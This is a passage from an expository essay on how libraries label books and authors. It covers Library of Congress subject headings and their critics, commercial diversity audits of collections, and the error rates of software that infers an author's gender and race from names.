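A subject heading is a standard phrase in a catalogue record that describes what a book is about. Most large American libraries take theirs from the Library of Congress's list. Under the library's *Subject Headings Manual*, a cataloguer identifies what the book is mainly about and picks the most specific headings that fit. A topic normally has to fill at least a fifth of the book, and six headings are usually enough. Editions of *Passing* typically have headings such as "African American women—Fiction" and "Passing (Identity)—Fiction".

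Cataloguing by hand already flattens books, because a topic gets a subject heading only if it takes up about a fifth of the book. If the narrator's deaf brother appears in a tenth of a novel's scenes, the novel gets no heading for deafness. Readers who search by subject for deaf characters won't find it, and commercial audits that use headings to match books to identity groups will miss it too.

Headings and shelf numbers should describe a book, not its author, but cataloguers have sometimes confused the two. Berendt, Karadeniz and colleagues (2023), in *Bias, Diversity, and Challenges to Fairness in Classification and Automated Text Analysis*, retell the experience of Dorothy Porter, who was a librarian at Howard, a historically Black university, in the 1930s. Many white libraries shelved every book by a Black writer, even James Weldon Johnson's poems, under 325, the Dewey number for colonization.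 "And that was stupid to me," Porter said, and she reclassified the books by their contents.

Berendt and colleagues warn that programs can learn such habits. The German National Library, for example, classifies new material with AI that learns from existing subject cataloguing. A program trained on the shelves Porter saw would have learned to classify Black poets under 325, and would have scored well when tested on other books from the same shelves.

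### Critics of the headings

Sanford Berman, an American librarian, made the first sustained attack on the Library of Congress's list of subject headings in *Prejudices and Antipathies* (1971). He proposed changes to some 225 headings about people, including "Jewish question" and "Yellow peril". Berman assumed that better words would fix the problem. In *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies* (2005), Steven Knowlton found that the library had changed 39% of the headings he listed almost exactly as Berman wanted and another 24% in part.

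Some changes to subject headings take years for political reasons. In 2014 students at Dartmouth College asked the Library of Congress to drop the heading "Illegal aliens". The library agreed in 2016, but Republicans in the House of Representatives objected, and the heading lasted until 2021.

Hope Olson's *The Power to Name* (2002) examines the assumptions behind the wording of subject headings. Olson traces modern cataloguing to Charles Cutter's rules of 1876, which told cataloguers to follow the usage of "the public", as if there were only one. A list written for a single public treats the majority as the default and everyone else as a special case, even after insulting words are corrected. For example, there are headings for "Women authors" because "Authors" does not bring women to mind.

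Emily Drabinski, one of the three critics of rule 9.7, argues in *Queering the Catalog* (2013) that corrections never settle a catalogue. The words people use for themselves vary between places and generations and keep changing, so a heading that is correct now later becomes an embarrassment. A corrected catalogue may mislead more, because it looks neutral. She wants librarians to teach readers that the catalogue is the work of particular people at a particular time. Her view seems right about catalogues in general, but it is less help to a reader who searches alone at home and sees only the results. Knowlton's figures also suggest that many corrections last for decades.

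In their article *Imagining* (2015), Marisa Duarte and Miranda Belarde-Lewis argue that colonial institutions classified Indigenous peoples in order to govern them, and that library systems still follow that way of thinking. The Library of Congress files most books about Native peoples under the history of the Americas, with the nations in alphabetical order, so books about neighbouring nations with close ties can end up far apart. A book on a living nation's law or medicine may sit among the history books. Duarte and Belarde-Lewis want librarians to work with Indigenous communities and begin from how those communities organise what they know.

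Thompson summarises the work of Frank Exner, Little Bear, on North American Indian names, which for some people form a sequence that tells the story of their life. An authority record has one main heading, so it presents one of these names as the real one and the rest as variants.

### Shared terms and alternative lists

Libraries keep using the shared list of subject headings, despite its faults, because searching depends on it. Suppose one novel's blurb says "queer", another says "gay", and a third, from the 1950s, says "homosexual". A keyword search for "gay" finds only one of them. If a cataloguer has given all three the same heading, one search finds them all, in any library that uses the list. Anderson and Liu (2025), in *Adopting Critical Cataloging Practices Post Diversity Audit*, weigh this benefit against the usual complaints that subject headings are inconsistent, slow to change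 and poor on certain topics. Formal changes must go through the Library of Congress, which takes a long time, and if a library uses its own words instead, its records may no longer match other libraries'.

Some communities have built their own lists of terms. The Homosaurus began in the 1990s at an LGBT archive in Amsterdam and is now an international vocabulary for LGBTQ topics. It has many terms that the Library of Congress lacked; in 2016 Thompson noted that the Library's main list had neither "queer" nor "genderqueer". Libraries generally add Homosaurus terms to a record and keep the standard headings, so a reader can search by either.

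The Brian Deer classification arranges library shelves by the relations of First Nations to one another and to their lands, and makes room for subjects such as treaties and land claims. Deer, a Mohawk librarian from Kahnawake, near Montreal, devised it in the 1970s for the library of the National Indian Brotherhood, a Canadian political organisation. He expected each library to adapt it to the nations it served, and several have, including the Xwi7xwa Library at the University of British Columbia. Such adaptation makes the scheme far better than a general one at keeping local distinctions, but the same shelf number may mean different things in different libraries.

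Adding terms preserves more than replacing them, but it takes more work. Anderson and Liu cite a survey in which 86% of respondents said having too few staff for description work was a barrier.

### What labelling by hand takes

Bradford College, in the north of England, tried to label the authors in its fiction collection accurately. In *The Diversity Audit* (2025), Parkinson, a lecturer who also works in the library, describes a spreadsheet of 939 titles by 671 people, with columns for ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender, sexuality, disability, neurodivergence and economic hardship. Parkinson left a box blank unless the author had spoken publicly about that part of their identity or there was a verifiable source, such as historical letters.

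Parkinson managed six to eight authors an hour. At that rate, 671 authors would take between 84 and 112 hours, not counting the time needed to look at what the books are about. In November 2024 Parkinson began giving Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, twenty authors at a time, and it gathered the information in about eight hours over three days. By late January Parkinson had entered just over 600 authors. Parkinson checked the results regularly and had to correct them only where Copilot had found nothing.

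The strict rule on evidence avoids most misclassification, but it makes the totals hard to interpret. If 40 of the 671 authors were gay and 25 had said so publicly, the audit would count 25, and the other 15 would be indistinguishable from straight authors who had never mentioned their sexuality. The audit makes one exception to the rule. It assumes that some authors are white, but classifies everyone else only on evidence. Parkinson links this to the fact that white people, and white British people especially, seldom state their ethnicity. Without the exception, the audit would have found hardly any white authors. The gender menu has the same flaw as Wikidata's property, because it offers "female" and "transgender" as alternatives.

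Hand labels can also show what a category conceals. Choi and Kang (2025), in *An analysis of poet demographic and thematic diversity in a poetry collection*, coded the race and ethnicity of the poets in a collection from poets.org that had recently been used to train a program to sort poems by theme. Compared with the census, most underrepresented groups were well represented, but Latino poets were not. Some of the gap could come from who did the labelling, since the researchers labelled the poets while people answered the census for themselves. Choi and Kang also measured the variety of the poems using entropy, which can show what is lost when categories are merged. They found that poems from underrepresented groups made the collection more varied in theme and language, so a program trained without them would have learned from a narrower range of themes.

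### Self-identification, #OwnVoices and privacy

All these efforts treat the author's own statement as the best evidence. Such statements are more reliable when authors make them freely, and a label that rewards disclosure can pressure authors to disclose.

In 2015 the Dutch novelist Corinne Duyvis proposed the hashtag #OwnVoices to recommend children's and young adult books about marginalised characters by authors who shared the character's identity. It met a need, because a count of disabled characters does not show whether disabled people wrote any of them. Publishers and reviewers soon used it as a marketing category, and readers began to ask whether particular authors qualified. Becky Albertalli, who had written a popular novel about a gay teenager, was criticised for years as a straight woman telling somebody else's story. In August 2020 she came out as bisexual and said the scrutiny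 had pushed her into it.

The American nonprofit We Need Diverse Books stopped using the term #OwnVoices in 2021, saying that it was vague and could put authors in unsafe positions. It now uses the words that authors choose for themselves. The #OwnVoices label also flattened identity, because it showed that an author and a character had something in common but not what they shared. A Deaf author writing about a Deaf girl and a Korean American author writing about a Korean American boy got the same label.

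Princeton's cataloguing guidance, *375 Gender*, borrows three questions from Thompson: whether the information could harm the author, whether the author consents to sharing it, and whether it will help a reader search. These questions work well for a living author whom a cataloguer can email. For long-dead writers the risk of harm is much smaller, and reviewers of Thompson's article pointed out that historians might want to find, say, nineteenth-century women who wrote about suffrage. Thompson limited the argument to living authors, but the PCC's ban also covers dead ones.

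Thompson suggests that catalogues link to authors' websites, where authors control what they disclose. This would preserve authors' own words but make their identities hard to count. Lockhart, King and Munsch, by contrast, surveyed social scientists about their gender, race, sexuality and disability, and could report totals without identifying anyone. Publishers could survey their authors in the same way, but readers could not use the results to search for authors, and a survey cannot include the dead.

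## Automated diversity audits of library collections

At Bradford College, Parkinson could label six to eight authors an hour by hand. A town library with forty thousand books might hold the work of twenty thousand authors, and labeling them at that pace would take one person well over a year. Since 2021 the companies that sell books to American libraries have offered automated diversity audits, which do a similar job in days or weeks.

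Librarians had been auditing their shelves by hand for some years before automated tools appeared. They usually took a sample of the books, looked at covers and illustrations, and sometimes read a few pages. Interest grew in 2020, when the murder of George Floyd led many American institutions to examine their record on race and the pandemic closed libraries to the public, giving some staff time for the work. In summer 2021 Ingram, the country's biggest book distributor, and Baker & Taylor, then the biggest supplier to libraries, launched automated audits. Baker & Taylor included its tool in subscriptions to collectionHQ, a service for analysing a library's stock, and sold one-time consultations to non-subscribers, according to Information Today's *Baker & Taylor Rolls Out Diversity Analysis Tool for Library Collections* (2021). OverDrive, which supplies ebooks and audiobooks to most American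 public libraries, soon added its own audit.

### The study by Walsh and colleagues

Much of what outsiders know about these products comes from Walsh and colleagues. They ran an anonymous survey in January 2025, which 99 public library workers in 26 states answered, and interviewed 14 library staff between July 2023 and January 2025. They also found 35 purchases directly connected with audits in a database of government spending, and reviewed the vendors' documentation and webinars.

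The survey went out through professional mailing lists, and people who care about diversity audits were presumably more likely to answer. Of the respondents, 68% said their library had done an audit, compared with 46% of public libraries in a 2022 Library Journal survey. Audits had been spreading, since Library Journal's 2019 figure was 5.5%, but it is hard to know how much of the gap between 46% and 68% is due to growth and how much to the sample. The study is more reliable on how the tools work and what interested librarians think of them than on how common audits are.

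As far as Walsh and colleagues could establish, none of these audits used AI. They label books by fixed rules, so a book with a certain subject heading, or on a certain list, gets a certain label. Such a system is easier to criticise than a program that has learned its own patterns, because anyone who can see the rules can check them. But only OverDrive gives libraries the full set of headings it uses, about 500 of them. One interviewee thought there was an element of "smoke and mirrors" in the other audits.

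### One library's audit

Baker County Library District, in rural Oregon, bought Ingram's audit. The library emails Ingram a list of ISBNs, the numbers that identify each edition of a book, and Ingram looks them up in its database of titles that it considers diverse. Eleven librarians on Ingram's staff maintain the database using reviews, publishers' data and Library of Congress subject headings, according to *Ingram iCurate inClusive*, Library Journal's review of the product. Each book found in the database gets one or more of eleven labels, such as "Asian Interest" or "Mental Health". Ingram then counts the labels, compares the totals with the average for its other library customers, and after two weeks sends back charts and a list of books to buy.

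Baker County Library District's *iCurate inClusive* reports that 7,190 of the library's 46,727 items (15%) had at least one label, compared with an average of 14%. Among books for teenagers, the share was 34%, compared with an average of 25%. "Black Interest" was the most common label, with 2,349 items, and "Muslim Interest" was the least common, with 192.

The other 39,537 items, 85% of the collection, went into a category called "Other Items". This category holds everything the designers regard as the default, unlike the census's "some other race". It could include both a novel about a Finnish mining town and a celebrity's diet book.

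The labels also do not separate authors from subjects. Library Journal reports that Ingram counts both books about the experiences of an underrepresented group and books by authors known to belong to one. *Giovanni's Room*, by a Black author about white characters, would qualify as "Black Interest", and so would a white historian's book on slavery. Because So's figure of 95% white novelists counts only authors, it can't be usefully compared with Baker County's 15%.

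The eleven counts add up to 8,387, which is 1,197 more than the number of labelled items, so some books have several labels. The charts do not show which labels occur together. Among the library's teen fiction, 202 items were labelled "Black Interest" and 359 "LGBTQIA+ Interest", so anywhere from none to all of the 202 could have both labels. A librarian who wanted to know whether a Black gay teenager could find a character like himself would have to go back to the spreadsheet of individual titles. The flattening here happens when the labels are totalled, and someone could undo it in an afternoon.

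The comparison with other libraries has a weakness too. The 14% average describes what Ingram's customers own, and most of them buy from the same mainstream publishers. A library that matches it is typical, which may be worth knowing, but the average is the same for a county with many Latino residents as for one with hardly any.

### Three lists of categories

All three large vendors use BISAC codes, which publishers assign to tell booksellers what kind of book they are getting. Two also use Library of Congress headings, and each vendor adds its own lists of titles. The table is based on the comparison by Walsh and colleagues, who studied the products before Baker & Taylor closed.

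| | Baker & Taylor (collectionHQ) | Ingram | OverDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Both kinds of heading, curated lists, additions by libraries | Both kinds of heading, staff lists, manual review | BISAC codes, staff lists, award winners |
| Books covered | Books from any seller | English-language print books that Ingram sells | Digital books that OverDrive sells |
| Number of categories | 12 | 11 | 16 |
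| Black people | "Black" | "Black Interest" | "African American"; "African" |
| Asian people | "Asian & Pacific Islander", with five subgroups | "Asian Interest" | "Asian" |
| Indigenous peoples | "Indigenous" | "Indigenous Interest" | "Indigenous" |
| Religion | "Religion", with five subgroups | "Muslim Interest"; "Jewish Interest" | "Religion" |
| Women | None | None | "Women" |
| Price | Free to subscribers; otherwise up to $13,500 or more in the first year | $1,500 for one age group, $4,200 for all | Free to customers |

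None of these schemes follows the consistent principle that Bowker and Star looked for. They list groups of people alongside social problems ("Substance Abuse & Addictions"), places ("Non-US Geography") and the vague "Multicultural". A self-help book about anxiety counts toward the headline percentage in the same way as a novel by a Cherokee writer, so a library could raise its score considerably without buying any books by or about members of minorities. In Baker County's adult 600s, the Dewey section that includes medicine, 50 of the 153 labelled items had the label "Mental Health".

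collectionHQ's customer guide *Diversity, Equity and Inclusion Analysis* (2022) explains that the default view counts every copy. Ten copies of one bestseller therefore raise the percentage as much as ten different novels would, unless the librarian switches to counting titles.

The choice of headings determines which books the software detects, as examples from Walsh and colleagues show. Alison Bechdel's memoir *Fun Home* is largely about her own and her father's homosexuality. Its publisher's BISAC codes include one for LGBTQ+ comics, but the Library of Congress headings in Seattle's catalogue mention only Bechdel, cartoonists and comics. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* has library headings for slavery and African American women, but its BISAC codes describe it as literary and popular fiction. An audit based only on BISAC codes would miss *Beloved*, and one based only on library headings would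 miss *Fun Home*. Vendors compile lists of titles partly to fill such gaps.

Neither system connects Salman Rushdie's *The Satanic Verses* with Islam, so only a person could give it a "Muslim" label. Vendors often claim to leave out books that portray a group harmfully. Many Muslims consider Rushdie's novel blasphemous, while many of its admirers consider it one of the great novels about migration from a Muslim background. Whoever decides whether the novel counts as Muslim representation settles a long argument for every library that buys the audit, and the libraries will not see the reasoning.

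collectionHQ offers a partial remedy by letting a library remove a title from a category or add one. If enough libraries remove the same title, it disappears from the category for everyone. That should catch plain mistakes. It seems less suited to cases in which a few libraries know a community well and the rest do not, because the few would be outvoted.

### Wrong labels and broad ones

One vendor's report labelled Sharri Markson's *What Really Happened in Wuhan* (2021) "Asian Interest". Markson is a Jewish Australian journalist, and the book is about the origins of COVID-19. Its BISAC codes cover contagious diseases, geopolitics, conspiracy theories and travel in China, and the travel code probably triggered the label. The book does not help a librarian who wants Asian American families to find themselves on the shelves, but a program that matches headings cannot distinguish it from a book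 about such a family.

Baker & Taylor's rules put a title with the heading "Cooking, Middle Eastern" and a mention of Arab Americans in "Middle Eastern & North African". The rule is reasonable enough for one book, but publishers put out so many cookbooks that one librarian looking for Indigenous and Middle Eastern nonfiction was recommended mostly those. Another asked why a vendor put books about basketball only in its "Black interest" category. In that case, whoever wrote the rule seems to have relied on a stereotype.

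These examples show the kinds of mistake that matching on headings produces, but not how often it produces them. Measuring an error rate would require an agreed list of books that are truly of "Asian interest", and nobody has one. A panel of Asian American readers could judge a sample of labelled books, and the results would be interesting, but no authority could settle their disagreements.

Overly broad labels drew more complaints than incorrect ones. A librarian who serves a Tribal Nation told Walsh and colleagues that vendors treat a book about Cherokee life as if it had something to do with the Mandan people of North Dakota. A survey respondent compared the single category "Indigenous" to a category called "European". Others made the same complaint about "Black", and one respondent said the audit had overlooked the library's "HUGE collection" of African literature. OverDrive separates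 "African" from "African American", but its *Diversity Audit for Library Content Inventory* lists 48 "African" titles and 1,078 "African American" titles for a group of libraries north of Boston.

Another librarian, in a Massachusetts suburb with a large and growing Bengali population, wanted to know how well the library served those residents. No vendor's scheme had a Bengali category, so the library did its own audit by hand. Baker & Taylor has since added "South Asian", which covers Bengali books along with Punjabi and Sri Lankan ones. Library Journal explains that Ingram does not offer custom categories as part of its service, to keep the price down.

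That is a fair commercial reason, and fixed categories also let libraries compare their results, which they cannot do if they use different lists. But vendors could store detailed labels and merge them only for comparisons, as the Census Bureau does with answers to the Hispanic question. The people recording the labels would then have to find out much more about each book.

WebJunction's *Multicultural Picture Books* describes Diverse BookFinder, a free tool that researchers at Bates College in Maine created with a federal grant. It catalogues picture books with Black, Indigenous and other characters of color. A librarian uploads a file and learns which groups appear in the library's picture books and how they appear. For the latter, the tool sorts the books into nine types, such as "Beautiful Life" for stories focused on identity. This is more informative than a percentage. Two libraries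 may each own fifty picture books with Indigenous characters, but if one library's are all folktales, its readers could easily conclude that Indigenous people lived only long ago.

This care limits the database's coverage. *Audit Process*, a library's account of checking its shelves against Diverse BookFinder, notes gaps among new releases, which the project had yet to catalogue, and among books from before 2002, which it does not collect. The database now includes chapter books and young adult novels, according to School Library Journal's *SLJ Reviews the Diverse BookFinder Database*. It selects books by the race or culture of their characters, so it leaves out a story about a white child in a wheelchair. Only four respondents to the survey by Walsh and colleagues reported using it, compared with 24 for Ingram.

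### What librarians make of the audits

In the survey, 70 respondents (90%) called vendor audits somewhat or very effective at delivering quick results for a large collection, and 64 (82%) said the same about producing evidence for managers, boards and the public. Some also liked the comparison with other libraries because it helped them answer critics. But 32 (41%) called the audits not too or not at all effective at responding to community needs, and 36 (40%) trusted them less than an audit by their own staff.

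These answers are reasonably consistent. A librarian who would not use a chart to choose books for Bengali families can still request one, receive it in two weeks, and use it to persuade the library board to release money. The figures also mean that 60% trusted the vendor at least as much as their own colleagues, perhaps because people who audit by hand get tired, disagree with each other, and rarely finish. Only 40 respondents had said that their library used a commercial audit, but roughly twice as many rated the tools, so some of the ratings probably come from people who knew the tools only by reputation.

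Interviewees repeatedly worried about the quality of the underlying data. One who had worked with catalogue records pointed out that publishers assign many of the headings and are not necessarily librarians. Several thought the records had worsened since the pandemic, as suppliers lost staff and their costs rose. Designing the categories carefully would not fix this, because if a book has a missing heading and is not on a staff list, it becomes an "Other Item".

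The customer guide for collectionHQ calls the tool a "first step" in finding titles to consider for an audit, and a reviewer in Library Journal's *Diversity Equity and Inclusion Analysis Powered CollectionHQ* likewise described it as a way to begin an audit, not an audit in itself. But a library that bought the tool because it was short of staff is likely to stop after the first step.

### When the auditor sells the books

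Half of the survey's respondents were somewhat or very concerned that a vendor might have a conflict of interest when it audits a collection and then recommends its own titles. One respondent was not concerned, reasoning that collectionHQ does not sell books and so has no reason to be biased, but the book distributor Baker & Taylor owned collectionHQ at the time.

Vendors openly use diversity audits to sell books. Ingram's *Collection Development Services* advertises "shoppable" lists of the most popular diverse titles, and OverDrive's *Diversity Audits for Schools* includes a list called "Diversity Shopping Shortcut". OverDrive's report for the libraries north of Boston has charts of "Unowned Diverse Titles", which show that the libraries owned 422 of the 2,104 books on its main LGBTQ+ list for young readers. A bar that is 80% empty looks like a failure, although no library has a reason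 to own every book on the list.

Libraries do buy books after audits. The largest group of respondents (28%) estimated that their library spent between $5,000 and $9,000 per audit, including the new books, and three estimated more than $30,000. The Seattle Public Library acquired about 1,500 new titles, nearly 4,700 copies in all, after three vendor audits in 2023. Vendors earn much less from the audits themselves. One large Midwestern library paid Ingram about $3,600 a year for audits over three years, but spent at least $9.9 million with OverDrive, whose audit is free, between 2021 and mid-2024.

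All this shows that vendors have a motive to distort audit results, but it is weaker evidence that they do. A vendor that wanted to sell as many books as possible would tell every library that it was behind, but Ingram told Baker County that it was slightly ahead. Walsh and colleagues do not think profiting from audits is wrong in itself. A library that finds a gap has to buy books from somebody, and a list with prices saves work.

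The subtler problem is which books the audits count and recommend. Ingram ranks its recommendations by how well they sell to public libraries, so the books that many libraries already own come first. OverDrive counts only the books it sells, and Ingram only those it stocks or has stocked, so a history that a tribal press sells directly may not count in a library's audit. If a few thousand libraries fill their gaps from the same ranked list, their collections will look more diverse but also more alike. Walsh and colleagues raise this only as a possibility, and nobody seems to have tested it by comparing collections before and after audits.

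Librarians in Hawai'i had a similar argument in the late 1990s, when the state librarian signed a large contract that handed book selection to Baker & Taylor. Librarians campaigned against it. One compared the arrangement to putting a supermarket chain in charge of school lunches: "The kids will be fed what makes a profit." The librarians argued that a company choosing centrally could not meet the needs of Native Hawaiian communities.

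Walsh and colleagues see today's complaints as a continuation of that dispute. The two cases are only partly alike, since in Hawai'i the company chose the books, while a librarian who receives an audit can ignore the list. But a librarian who has one afternoon to spend a grant, and a spreadsheet of ranked titles ready to order, may end up with much the same books that the company would have chosen.

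### Diversity as a number to manage

Scholars of race have a more basic objection, which would apply even to a perfectly accurate audit with no commercial motive. In one version, Hanna and colleagues object to treating race as an attribute like height. Walsh and colleagues also draw on the literary scholar Jodi Melamed, who argues in *Represent and Destroy* (2011) that American institutions took over the idea of diversity after the Second World War and turned it into a commodity. In her account, this hides racial exploitation and helps it continue. Diverse literature is one of her main examples, since it can let readers feel informed about racism, and people at universities feel that their institutions are open, without changing anyone's wages or housing.

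For *On Being Included* (2012), Sara Ahmed interviewed people whose job was to promote diversity at universities. They often found that producing a document took the place of doing what it described. Ahmed's own university received a high mark for its written policy on race equality, and its head took the mark to mean that the university was good at race equality. A diversity audit could easily have the same effect, because a library board that hears "15%, and the average is 14%" may decide there is nothing left to do.

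Seattle's library is evidence against Ahmed's worry, because it bought about 1,500 titles after its audit. The purchases do not answer Melamed's criticism, since she thinks institutions are comfortable with buying books. Her argument is hard to test, and she asks for changes that no librarian can make. A branch manager who finds almost nothing by Latino authors on the shelves can fix that within months, and readers who borrow the books will be better off, even if the books do nothing about wages. Still, both critics identify a problem with setting a target for the number of diverse books, which gives staff no reason to ask whether the books are any good or whether anybody in the neighbourhood wants them.

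Lack of demand is also a practical problem, especially in small places. In Book Riot's *One Staff Member, One Budget, One Community* (2026), the Association for Rural & Small Libraries reports on a survey of its members, most of whom serve fewer than 5,000 people. In the survey, 56% said their budget kept them from building a diverse collection, and 42% said they lacked local demand for certain titles. The library director in Elkader, Iowa, described books that met every criterion and then sat on the new shelf for months. Ingram's full audit would cost such a library a large part of its book budget.

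### After Baker & Taylor

The market has changed considerably since Walsh and colleagues collected their data. In June 2025 Baker & Taylor sold collectionHQ to Valsoft, which buys and keeps software businesses. collectionHQ kept its name and managers, according to Information Today's *Valsoft Acquisition of collectionHQ Will Expand the Company Into New Markets* (2025). In October Baker & Taylor began to close after nearly two hundred years. American Libraries' *Baker & Taylor to Cease Operations* (2025) attributes its troubles to a 2022 cyberattack, a fall in library orders after the pandemic, and a lender that declared its loans in default. A rival had agreed to buy its assets, but the deal fell through on the day it was due to close.

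Thousands of libraries had to find another supplier. NPR's *A 200-year-old book distributor is closing* (2026) reports that around 2,000 of them had opened accounts with Ingram by January 2026. Each can now buy its books, its audit and its list of recommended titles from the same company, and has fewer alternatives if it dislikes the audit's categories.

The audits have outlived the company that helped to popularise them. In August 2026 collectionHQ was still offering its version to subscribers and as a separate product, according to its page *Diversity, Equity and Inclusion (DEI) Analysis*. OverDrive was still advertising free audits to public libraries in March 2026 and to American schools in August. Ingram was selling its audit in June 2025, and *Trending Curated Lists* (2026) shows that it was still publishing free lists of recommended books in September 2026. These products stayed on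 offer while the federal government was attacking diversity programmes, although a vendor can keep a web page up long after customers stop buying.

Newer products do more than count. LibraryIQ (2025), which sells data tools to libraries, announced a partnership with Ingram to help libraries find gaps in their collections. Its diversity tool builds shopping carts from lists of recommended titles. It also lists "weeding candidates", which LibraryIQ describes as diverse items that haven't circulated. The books that sat on the shelf in Elkader would be on that list, so a label that helped bring a book into the library can also help a librarian choose it for removal.

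The respondent who believed that collectionHQ had no ties to a bookseller was wrong in January 2025. Those ties had ended by July, but in June 2026 collectionHQ (2026) announced a joint programme with the bookseller Ingram and a third company, Growing Libraries. The programme uses demographic data on individual households to show a library who lives nearby, finds gaps in the collection, and helps the library to buy books that fill them. This only partly answers the most common complaint in the survey, that audits ignore the local community, because the household data describes the residents and not the books. It might show the library in the Massachusetts suburb exactly how many Bengali families live there, but to find out whether it has enough books for them, the library would still need somebody to have labelled the books "Bengali".

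## Inferring an author's gender and race from a name

Catalogue records leave out most facts about an author's life but nearly always give a name. Software can use these names to label a whole library, or a century of journals, in minutes. The labels are ascribed identities, because the software assigns each author the gender or race most common among people with the same name.

### From a table of names to a label

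The method begins with reference data, a table that lists people's names alongside their gender or race. For each name *n* and group *g*, the software takes the number of people in the table who have the name and belong to the group, and divides it by everyone who has the name:

P(*g* | *n*) = N(*n*, *g*) ÷ N(*n*)

The software assigns everyone who shares a name to the group with the largest share for that name in its table. If 77% of the Leslies in the table are women, it labels every Leslie a woman and mislabels all the men, who make up the other 23%. It usually stores only the most likely category, without its probability, so someone who later reads "woman" cannot tell whether the label came from an ambiguous name like Leslie or a mostly female one like Mary.

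The percentages also depend on which people the table counts. These percentages come from Name Almanac's *Leslie*, which combines American birth records with the 2020 census.

| People in the table | Share of Leslies who are female |
|---|---|
| Babies born in 1930 | 10% |
| All babies on record, 1880–2025 | 71% |
| Everyone in the 2020 census | 82% |
| Babies born in 2025 | 92% |

Girls have outnumbered boys among babies named Leslie only since 1946. A novelist named Leslie born in 1930 is very probably a man, but software that relied on the 2020 census would label the novelist a woman with 82% confidence.

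Gender is easier to infer from most first names. The Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026) reports that for most first names, at least 95% of the people with the name are the same sex. But women's names are more varied. About 16% of American men have one of the ten most common male names, while a little under 8% of women have one of the ten most common female names, so a table of a given size has fewer examples of a typical woman's name than of a typical man's.

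Tools that infer gender from names differ mainly in where their tables of names come from. *Improving fair name-based prediction of gender in scientific communities* (Guariglia Migliore, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2025) describes several. Gender API, a commercial service, uses government records and can take a person's country into account. Wiki-Gendersort, which is free, counts words such as "he" and "her" on the English Wikipedia pages associated with a name. If the masculine words are at least three times as common as the feminine ones, it labels the name male. Most of the popular tools are commercial, and their makers disclose little about how they work.

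### What the census table makes of Nella Larsen

American tools that infer race often start from a census table of surnames. Some surnames point strongly to one group. The Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017) notes that over 87% of people named Washington are Black and almost 98% of people named Yoder are white. But Name Census' *What are the 5,000 Most Common Last Names in the U.S.?* reports that 71% of people named Smith are white and 23% are Black. Software that used only the surname would label every Smith white, including about 565,000 Black people. Slavery left many Black Americans with the same English surnames as white Americans, so this problem affects them more than most groups.

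The table omits any surname that fewer than 100 people reported. The 2010 census recorded 6.3 million different surnames, 62% of which belonged to only one person each, according to Carolina Demography (2016). That year's table listed only 162,253 of them, but those covered 295 million people, according to Histopolis' *"Larsen" Surname*. That is about 95% of the population. The other 5% have rare surnames, so the table would omit a novelist with a unique hyphenated surname, for example.

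The table includes Nella Larsen's surname. The 2010 census counted 55,960 Larsens, 94.16% of them white and 0.51% (285 people) Black, according to Name Census' *Larsen last name popularity, history, and meaning*. A tool would label her white, with enough confidence to satisfy almost any researcher.

The label "white" is wrong, since neither Nella Larsen nor her country considered her white. But her surname came from her Scandinavian stepfather, so it is evidence of the Danish household that the label "Black American novelist" leaves out. The tool loses this evidence too, because its table has no Danish category and puts Danish people under "white".

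### Adding an address

Health researchers often combine the surname with the person's address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* describes its use to estimate the race of people covered by Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. For a surname *s* and an area *a*, the probability that a person belongs to group *r* is

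P(*r* | *s*, *a*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*a* | *r*) ÷ Σ P(*r*′ | *s*) × P(*a* | *r*′)

where the sum runs over all the groups *r*′. P(*r* | *s*) comes from the surname table, and P(*a* | *r*) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. The formula assumes that within a racial group, people's surnames have nothing to do with where they live.

By Bayes' rule, P(*a* | *r*) is proportional to the group's share of the area divided by its share of the country. This makes the calculation easy to do by hand. Suppose a Smith lives in an area that is 60% Black, 32% white and 8% other, in a country that is 12% Black, 64% white and 24% other. The three scores are

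- Black: 23.11 × (60 ÷ 12) = 115.6
- White: 70.90 × (32 ÷ 64) = 35.5
- Other: 5.99 × (8 ÷ 24) = 2.0

Dividing each score by their total, 153, gives a 76% probability that this Smith is Black and a 23% probability that they are white. The surname alone would have given the label "white", but adding the address changes it to "Black".

For a Larsen, the address would have to be much stronger evidence. With the same national shares, Black neighbours would have to outnumber white ones by about 35 to one before Black became likelier than white. Parts of Harlem may have come close to that ratio in the 1920s, but Larsen lived on Manhattan's Lower East Side later in life, so her race label could have changed when she moved.

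BISG rarely suits authors, because a book doesn't give the writer's home address. Journal articles often give an address, but it is usually a university's. Publishers seldom share their authors' home addresses. BISG also needs different tables for authors outside the United States, and for dead authors it needs tables for the neighbourhoods of their own time.

### How the tools compared with 19,924 scholars' own answers

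Lockhart, King and Munsch tested four gender tools and four race tools against their survey of 19,924 social scientists who had published in a sociology, economics or communication journal between 2015 and 2020. Because the survey also asked about nationality, parents' education and changes of name, the researchers could see whom the tools mislabeled as well as how often.

The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of the scholars. It misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men. If half the scholars had been women, it would have been wrong for about 2% of the men and 7% of the women. The error rate was 43% for Chinese women, and it was also above average for transgender and disabled scholars. The tool was wrong about every non-binary scholar because it has only two gender categories. This presumably also explains some of the errors for transgender scholars, who can also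 be non-binary.

Race was much harder to infer than gender. *What's in a Name?* reports that the tools assigned broad census categories with an overall accuracy of 47% to 86%. They misclassified white, Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean scholars less than 10% of the time, but Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African scholars between 55% and 80% of the time. They misclassified Black scholars from highly educated families 80% of the time. One plausible reason is that educated Black parents less often choose distinctively Black first names, so the tools would have little to go on besides a surname like Smith.

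The results for Filipino scholars probably stem from the surname catalogue of 1849, which the Spanish governor used to impose Spanish names and make people easier to sort. Software is likely to mislabel scholars with these names as Hispanic.

Software with these error rates would badly distort a count like So's, because it would miss more than half of the Black novelists but recognise more than nine in ten of the white ones.

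### Where the errors come from

Authors differ from the general population, and the tables mostly describe the general population. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2026), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities in the computer science coauthorship network*, labelled 5,670 American computer science professors and found that close to 20% were women. Suppose that 77% of all Leslies are women, in a country where half the people are. If the men and women in computer science have the same names as other people of their sex, the weights for a Leslie in the field are

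- Woman: 0.77 × (0.2 ÷ 0.5) = 0.308
- Man: 0.23 × (0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 0.368

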